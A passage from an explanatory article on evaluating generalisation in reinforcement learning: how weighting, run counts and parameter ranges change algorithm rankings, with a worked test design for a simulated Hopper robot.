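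Jayawardana and colleagues found such reversals with trained agents. They assigned random weights to the CartPole settings five times. PPO was the best of the four algorithms under one set of weights and the worst under another, where TRPO did far better. They compare this to traffic engineers in New York and Salt Lake City, who would weight intersections differently and could reasonably prefer different methods. Random weights are more erratic than those an engineer would choose, so the experiment shows that the order can change but gives little evidence of how often realistic weights would change it.

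The same group also asked how much the choice of one setting per task matters when researchers average over several tasks. They ranked four algorithms on every combination of one Pendulum, one HalfCheetah and one continuous-action MountainCar setting.

| Algorithm | Ranked first | Ranked last | Rank at default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 43% | 10% | 1 |
| TRPO | 26% | 18% | 2 |
| PPO | 19% | 24% | 3 |
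| TD3 | 12% | 48% | 4 |

A researcher who picked one combination at random would find that an algorithm other than SAC performed best 57% of the time. The default settings are still a fair summary of the combinations as a whole, because sorting the algorithms by their average rank over all combinations gives exactly the same order as the defaults.

Training and testing can also use the same parameter values in different proportions. Rajeswaran and colleagues drew torso masses for training from a normal distribution truncated at 3 and 9, which puts about 72% of draws between 4.5 and 7.5. They computed their table of returns on a grid, and an evenly spaced grid would put about half its masses in that range. Such a test includes a larger share of robots with unusually light or heavy torsos than training did, which helps a method that concentrates on the worst cases.

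A designer who picks settings after seeing results also changes how much each kind of environment counts in the comparison. Patterson and colleagues note that choosing a subset after running the algorithms biases the sample towards environments where those algorithms score well. Widening a range until a policy fails biases the sample towards environments where that policy does badly.

Random variation between training runs can also change which algorithm looks best. Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms 250 times on each of six small tasks to establish the correct ranking, then simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs, including for tuning. With three runs per configuration, the ranking was wrong in 47% of simulated papers on Acrobot and 7% on CartPole. With 30 runs, it was still wrong in 22% on Acrobot. Packer and colleagues' five runs are therefore too few to support small differences,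 such as those between EPOpt-PPO and PPO on Acrobot, though the 41-point gap on Hopper is about two and a half standard errors.

### Profiles, and samples of settings

A *performance profile* keeps the information that an average discards. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend plotting, for every score $\tau$, the share of results that exceed it:

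$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[y_k > \tau].$$

The $y_k$ are the $K$ individual scores, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A success rate is one point on such a curve. EPOpt's return table implies that the curves for $\epsilon = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ cross, so neither method is better at every threshold. If one method's curve lies above another's at every threshold, that method also has the higher mean.

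Common summary statistics can hide the failures that a test of generalisation is supposed to find. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the median stays the same even if nearly half the tasks score zero. They prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, because it is less sensitive to outliers and varies less between small samples. It suits comparisons across many tasks, but applied across settings it would discard the results from the worst quarter of the robots. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* averages each agent's returns over the 20 settings in a set before taking the interquartile mean, so bad settings affect the result, but readers can't tell whether an agent is weak in every setting or fails completely in a few.

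Standard deviations can hide failed runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO 100 times on a pendulum swing-up task. About 30% of the runs failed, with returns around zero, and these fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood found it laborious to read a separate profile for every algorithm and task across 59 tasks, so they suggest reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range. This measures variation between runs. A study of generalisation also needs to measure variation across settings, and pooling the two makes unreliable training look like a policy's sensitivity to settings.

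Profiles also don't show which parameter values a policy fails on. If one policy handles only short poles, another handles only long ones, and the test has equal numbers of both, their profiles are identical although they never succeed on the same pole. A profile depends on the mix of poles in the test, so a different mix would separate the two curves. A map of scores against the parameters, like the heatmaps that Packer and colleagues drew for MountainCar and Pendulum, shows where each policy fails.

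Training an agent for each of several hundred settings takes a lot of computation, so Jayawardana and colleagues tested ways to estimate the full average from fewer. Their preferred method uses k-means clustering to group settings with similar parameters. They train on the real setting closest to each group's centre and give it the combined weight of the group. The estimates became reasonably accurate once the sample included about half the settings, which is a modest saving. Clustering works badly when there are many parameters, so they recommend random sampling in that case. One of their random methods counts frequency twice, because it draws common settings more often and also gives them more weight. This made the algorithms look too good when failures were rare and too bad when failures were common.

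Clustering by parameter values also assumes that tasks with similar values are similar. But one cluster of pendulums can include both rods that the motor can lift directly and rods that it must swing up, so no single pendulum can represent the whole cluster. Grouping by dimensionless quantities, such as the torque limit divided by $mgl$, would be safer.

Testing a single policy takes relatively little compute because it requires no further training. Each of the 1,000 test episodes in the 2018 benchmark already had its own setting. If researchers published the setting next to each outcome, anyone could draw the heatmap and the profile. They could also recompute the average for their own conditions by multiplying each result by the ratio of its setting's new probability to its old one. This works only for settings that the test could have drawn, so reweighting the results from R and E could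 not give the score of a hopper with worn joints and everything else normal.

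## Choosing parameter ranges for simulated robots

Whether a hopper with worn joints belongs in a test depends on what the test's ranges represent. A designer may want them to cover the uncertainty about one real robot, or the variety among all the robots that will run the policy. A stress test is meant to find where the policy breaks, so its ranges don't represent any robots. Designers have mostly chosen ranges informally. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) described picking both training and test settings by hand as "common practice", and *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, still finds that ranges "stay largely empirical".

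### One robot, a fleet or a breaking point

Suppose a company builds a real hopper whose design values equal the 2018 benchmark's defaults. For one machine, the engineers weigh the torso to within 1% and measure the motors to within 4%. Joint friction changes with temperature, so they know it only to within 20%. These measurements are invented, but the reasoning would be the same with real ones.

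If the policy has to run on every hopper the company sells, the ranges become lopsided around the defaults. Batteries run down and motors age, so power may be 20% below the default but is hardly ever above it. Customers strap on loads of up to 30% of the torso's weight, which the simulator can model with a denser torso. Friction in neglected joints may be twice the normal level.

| Purpose | Motor power | Torso density | Joint friction |
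|---|---|---|---|
| One measured robot | 0.72 to 0.78 | 990 to 1,010 | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| A fleet in use | 0.60 to 0.77 | 980 to 1,300 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| Stress test | down from 0.75 until the policy fails | up from 1,000 until it fails | up from 0.8 until it fails |
| R in the 2018 benchmark | 0.60 to 0.90 | 750 to 1,250 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

About one in 230 of R's settings fits the measured robot, and one in five fits the fleet. R covers only 38% of the fleet's box and misses every hopper with joint friction above 1.1. A score on R is therefore a poor estimate of performance on either the measured robot or the fleet, though R is a reasonable training range for a developer who knows nothing about the robot. Uniform sampling suits neither case, because measurement errors cluster around the estimate and most customers may run their robots without a load.

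A stress test pushes each parameter in a chosen direction until the policy's success rate falls to a chosen level. The result is a limit, for example that the policy stays above that level until power drops to 0.5. The test also needs a specialist policy trained near each limit, to show whether the robot can still do the task where the original policy fails.

### Measuring the robot

System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from the behaviour of a real machine. Engineers send the robot a series of motor commands and record how its joints move. They replay the same commands in the simulator and adjust its parameters until the simulated movement matches the recording. They repeat the fit on several recordings and set each parameter's range from the spread of the estimates, with some allowance for wear.

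Recordings of a robot's movement may not determine each parameter separately. If every mass, motor torque and friction force doubles, the robot moves as before, so recordings can determine the ratio of power to weight while leaving both uncertain. Suppose they determine the ratio to within 3%, but power and density only to within 10% each. Drawing power and density independently from ranges of plus or minus 10% could then produce hoppers whose ratio is 18% below the estimate or 22% above it, which the recordings have already ruled out. Drawing the ratio and the density instead avoids this, as does weighing the torso.

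*What Transfers in Robot Learning* describes two methods that automate the loop. SimOpt shifts the distribution of simulator settings until simulated runs match real ones, and does not require a measure of success on the real robot. BayRn instead trains policies under different distributions, tests them on the real robot, and uses the results to choose the next distribution, so every candidate distribution requires real-robot trials.

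Engineers still have to decide which parameters to fit and how much to allow for wear, and the simulator may lack the right parameter. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), which fits motor models to recorded movement, warns that the real system is not guaranteed to lie inside the randomised ranges. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) takes its standard values from system identification and the manufacturer's specifications. It also tests on soft ground, on rough terrain and with altered feet, none of which the randomised parameters can represent. Its policy, trained with disturbances to its joint torques, kept walking for 60 seconds with all three random seeds.

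### Widening the ranges as the policy succeeds

Roboticists call training on many randomly drawn settings *domain randomisation*. In 2019 OpenAI automated the choice of ranges while training a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Training starts from a single setting. The algorithm then tests the policy with one parameter at the edge of its current range. It moves that edge outwards by a fixed step if the policy does well enough, and back in if the policy does badly. It does this for every edge of every parameter. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, points out that this turns randomisation into a curriculum, because the policy trains on harder settings only once it performs well on easier ones.

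Someone still has to choose the list of parameters, the success thresholds and the step size. The final range also depends on how long training lasts. A longer run may push the lower limit of Hopper's power from 0.50 to 0.45, even though nothing new has been learned about real motors. This does little harm in training, but if a designer uses the final range as a test, one policy's abilities will have set the test's difficulty, as PPO's did in 2018.

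Later versions differ mainly in when they stop widening the ranges. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a widely used simulation framework, provides automatic domain randomisation as a configurable curriculum. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) widens all ranges towards limits that the researchers set beforehand, once the policy reaches a given success rate. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, raise a parameter by one step only after the average return passes a threshold. If the agent misses the threshold too many times, their method abandons that sequence of settings and starts another. This stops impossible settings from using up the training budget, but it doesn't distinguish an impossible setting from one that needs more practice.

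Ray (2026), in *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, also widens ranges towards preset limits, using the network that predicts future reward to decide how far each upper limit should move. For a two-legged walker, the limits are 2.0 to 3.0 for ground friction, 0 to 0.2 for the frequency of pits and 0 to 0.01 for slope. Over 500 test settings drawn from the full ranges, the method averaged a reward of 127, against 111 for training on the full ranges from the start, with standard deviations of about 130. Ray calls the full ranges "feasible ranges" but reports no test in the main text of whether every setting is passable. Even the best agent had a slope-failure rate of 0.38, which may be because some combinations of pits and slopes are impassable or because the agents needed more than their million training steps.

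### Searching for the worst case

Robust reinforcement learning trains a policy to get the best score in the worst allowed setting, regardless of how likely that setting is. The designer fixes the set of allowed settings, and an adversary, often a second learning program, looks for the one in which the current policy earns least. The policy then trains in that setting, and the two steps alternate. The limits of the set matter far more than they would if settings were weighted by likelihood, because the adversary will seek out an impossible setting if the set contains one.

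*RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), offers six simulated tasks with fixed parameter sets of this kind and scores policies over an even grid of settings. The table shows the results for Hopper with three varying parameters, averaged over ten seeds. TD3 trained only on the default setting, while domain randomisation trained on settings drawn at random from the set. M2TD3 trained against an adversary that picks the parameters, and RARL trained against an adversary that pushes the hopper's foot.

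| Method | Return in the worst setting | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 274 | 1,193 |
| Domain randomisation | 245 | 1,688 |
| RARL | 170 | 276 |
| TD3 | 69 | 733 |

M2TD3 scores highest in the worst setting, and domain randomisation scores highest on average. RARL beats TD3 in the worst setting but scores far lower on average, which Zouitine and colleagues take as a sign that robust training can produce policies of little practical use. However, the standard Hopper gives 1 point for each step upright, so a hopper that stood still would score about 1,000. Even the best agents scored below 300 in their worst settings, so they must have fallen early. Zouitine and colleagues did not train specialists in those settings to check whether any policy can stay upright. If none can, the worst-case column mostly measures how long each hopper takes to fall.

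### Where recent benchmarks get their numbers

Zouitine and colleagues modelled their ranges on earlier experiments. The Hopper ranges come from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced M2TD3, and *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses them too. The torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, below the default of 3.53, so a policy can rank first without being tested on a torso of default mass or heavier.

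The 2022 paper notes that the Hopper sets with two or three parameters omit the default setting, so they lack a rough ceiling on worst-case scores. When a set includes the default, no policy's worst-case score can exceed the best possible score on the default task. Even where this ceiling exists, it does not show whether the other settings are solvable.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than sixty tasks and adds disturbances to the agent's observations, rewards and actions. For Hopper, it varies the lengths of the torso and foot, in settings inspired by an earlier paper on the OMPO algorithm. For Ant, a four-legged robot, it draws gravity between 9.81 and 19.82, so gravity is never weaker than Earth's. OMPO performed much worse with these changes than without them, but part of the drop on Ant is probably due to the extra weight, which would make the task harder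 for any policy.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scales Hopper's torso mass and floor friction together, from 0.1 to 3.0 times their defaults.

| Source | Parameter | Range, as a multiple of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Zouitine and colleagues | Floor friction | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Zouitine and colleagues | Torso mass | 0.03 to 0.85 |
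| Zouitine and colleagues | Thigh mass | 0.03 to 1.02 |
| Gu and colleagues | Torso length | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Gu and colleagues | Foot length | 0.74 to 1.26 |
| Usaratniwart and colleagues | Torso mass | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Usaratniwart and colleagues | Floor friction | 0.1 to 3.0 |

Two of these papers use the figures 0.1 and 3.0 for torso mass. In Usaratniwart and colleagues' paper they are multiples of the default, and in the other they are masses. As a result, about three quarters of Usaratniwart and colleagues' torsos are heavier than any in the other suite. The 2018 benchmark varied the strength of Hopper's motors, but none of these three papers does.

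Usaratniwart and colleagues train the policy only on the default hopper. An evolutionary search adjusts the reward function and keeps changes that raise the policy's score on 25 other settings. The final test uses 100 new settings. Their method averaged 1,674 on Hopper, compared with 1,260 for domain randomisation and 622 for plain PPO. With five runs per method, no difference between methods remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

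Their most useful result for choosing ranges is a map of scores on a 15-by-15 grid that extends both parameters to 4.5 times the default. On most tasks, the method still earned high returns when only one parameter exceeded 3.0, but returns dropped sharply when both did. This comparison, which the 2018 benchmark left out, suggests that a test with every parameter at an extreme understates how well a policy handles a single fault. Without specialists, though, the map cannot show whether any hopper with standard motors could move well when both parameters are 4.5 times the default.

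*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) uses a better source for its parameter ranges. Its agents control heating, ventilation and cooling in 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types. The commercial buildings follow ASHRAE 90.1, an energy-efficiency standard for buildings, and their ranges depend on the climate zone in which they are located. For instance, the windows' heat loss runs from 0.8 to 1.3 times the maximum that the standard allows in that zone. The houses come from a separate generator that reproduces the statistics of Québec's housing stock.

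Some judgement remains even here, since the factors 0.8 and 1.3 are choices. The researchers also narrowed the range of building sizes to 0.7 to 1.5 times the original because the simulator produced odd heating equipment outside that range. The house generator comes closer to the ideal because it imitates a real population. A robot maker could do the same with service records.

Building2Building is also the only one of these benchmarks that reports results for specialists. Taboga and colleagues trained one for each of 100 test houses to give an upper bound on achievable performance. The specialists did best, followed by a generalist that was given data such as floor area and year of construction, and then by a generalist without that data. Both generalists failed badly in a few houses where the specialists did well, so those houses were not too hard to control.

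That bound is reliable only if the specialists learn well. In a separate experiment on eight retail stores with a constant target temperature, PPO agents trained on a single store performed worse than an ordinary rule-based controller on all eight, in both seasons tested. A designer who used those agents as the reference would have overestimated the stores' difficulty.

### Whether simulated scores carry over to hardware

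Papers on real robots use ranges of similar width. *ODYSSEY* (2025) trains a four-legged robot with friction from 0.4 to 2.0 and motor gains from 0.8 to 1.2 times the default, the same relative width as Hopper's power range in R. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) uses static friction from 0.3 to 1.6 for a humanoid. For a wheeled robot, it varies joint stiffness from 0.3 to 3.0 times the default but joint friction by only 10% either way. It draws the stiffness uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so 52% of draws fall below the default, compared with 26% if they were uniform on a linear scale.

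There is little evidence that a good score over such ranges predicts success on the real robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained with and without randomisation scored about the same in simulation. Randomising the motor gains brought no clear benefit and did not improve success on the real bicycle. The paper calls this a heuristic finding, and it concerns only one robot, but it shows that randomising another parameter does not always help.

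*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) shows how a wide range can mislead. When a two-legged robot trained over a wide range of settings was tested in a second simulator, it dropped into a deep crouch and walked on its knees, which kept it stable across everything it had trained on. A test that counted only falls would have rated it highly. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* likewise reports that heavy randomisation can do worse than mild randomisation. *Physical AI* reports that moderate variation around a well-chosen value often beats a single estimate.

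These results concern training ranges. To find out whether a test range predicts performance on the robot, researchers would have to train about two dozen policies and compare their ranking over the simulated range with their ranking on the robot, which none of these papers does. The main limit would be the number of hardware trials. With 20 trials per policy and a success rate near 70%, the standard error of each rate is about 10 percentage points, so only large differences between policies would show.

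### A worked design for Hopper

The following plan applies these lessons to the invented fleet. Its compute estimates are rough because they use the training speed of the salamander robot mentioned earlier, about 55,000 simulated steps per second on one consumer graphics card. Hopper may run faster or slower.

The stated purpose of the test should be to estimate how a policy would perform on the hoppers that customers own. The designer records the source of each range limit (scales, motor tests, service records) and how common each value is. This takes a few days of measuring on perhaps ten machines and no computing.

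It helps to find which combinations of parameters affect the movement. Scaling power, density and friction by the same factor should leave the movement roughly unchanged, so the three parameters act approximately like two ratios, power to density and friction to density. In R the first ratio runs from 0.64 to 1.6 times its default. In the fleet it runs from 0.62 to 1.05, so the fleet test mostly covers hoppers that are weak for their weight. Treating the three parameters as two is only approximate because the legs keep their weight when the torso gets denser. Running one trained policy on 20 pairs of hoppers, with both ratios equal within each pair and 50 episodes each, would take under a minute and show how large the error is.

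**Checking solvability** takes the most compute. The designer draws 64 settings from the fleet, adds the eight corners of the box, and trains specialists on each, with two sets of hyperparameters, three random seeds and 15 million steps per run. That comes to 6.5 billion steps, or about 32 hours. If specialists succeed in all 64 random settings, the unsolvable share of the fleet is probably below 5%. If every run fails on a setting, it is worth training another specialist, starting from a policy that already works on a similar hopper. If that fails too, the designer should label the setting "unknown" and report results with and without such settings.

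Ten agents train on the default settings and ten on the fleet, for 50 million steps each. Training all 20 takes five hours. Each agent then plays 20 episodes in every cell of three 15-by-15 grids, one for each pair of parameters, with the third parameter at its default. If the grids include the default values, they also cover changes to one parameter at a time. Each agent also plays 20 episodes in each of 1,000 settings drawn from the fleet, where all the parameters vary at once. Testing all 20 agents takes under three and a half hours. Recording distance and falls separately requires no extra simulation and shows whether a hopper is too slow or falls over.

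**Plot score against distance from the default.** Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, build artificial tasks whose best policy they know by construction, and they sort unfamiliar states into nested boxes around the training region. The same idea works for physical parameters. With $c_i$ for the value of parameter $i$ and $c_{0,i}$ for its default, one suitable distance is

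$$d(c) = \max_i \left|\ln \frac{c_i}{c_{0,i}}\right|,$$

which treats halving and doubling alike. The plot should show the agents trained on the default, the agents trained on the fleet and the best specialist at each setting that has one. A falling specialist curve means that the hoppers are getting harder, while a widening gap below it means that the agent is falling short. A second plot should use the two ratios in place of the three parameters. A hopper with 20% less power and a 25% less dense torso is 0.29 from the default by the formula, but its power-to-density ratio is only 0.06 away. If the scores scatter less in the second plot, the ratios describe the task better. Both plots reuse the existing runs.

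The designer should publish the sampled settings in a file with one row per episode, giving the three parameter values, the seed, the distance covered and whether the hopper fell. The file would have about 670,000 rows and take up about 35 megabytes. A company whose customers carry heavier loads could then reweight the results for its own fleet. The designer should also release the sampling program, so that later groups can draw new settings from the same distribution instead of relying on test settings that agents may already have trained on.
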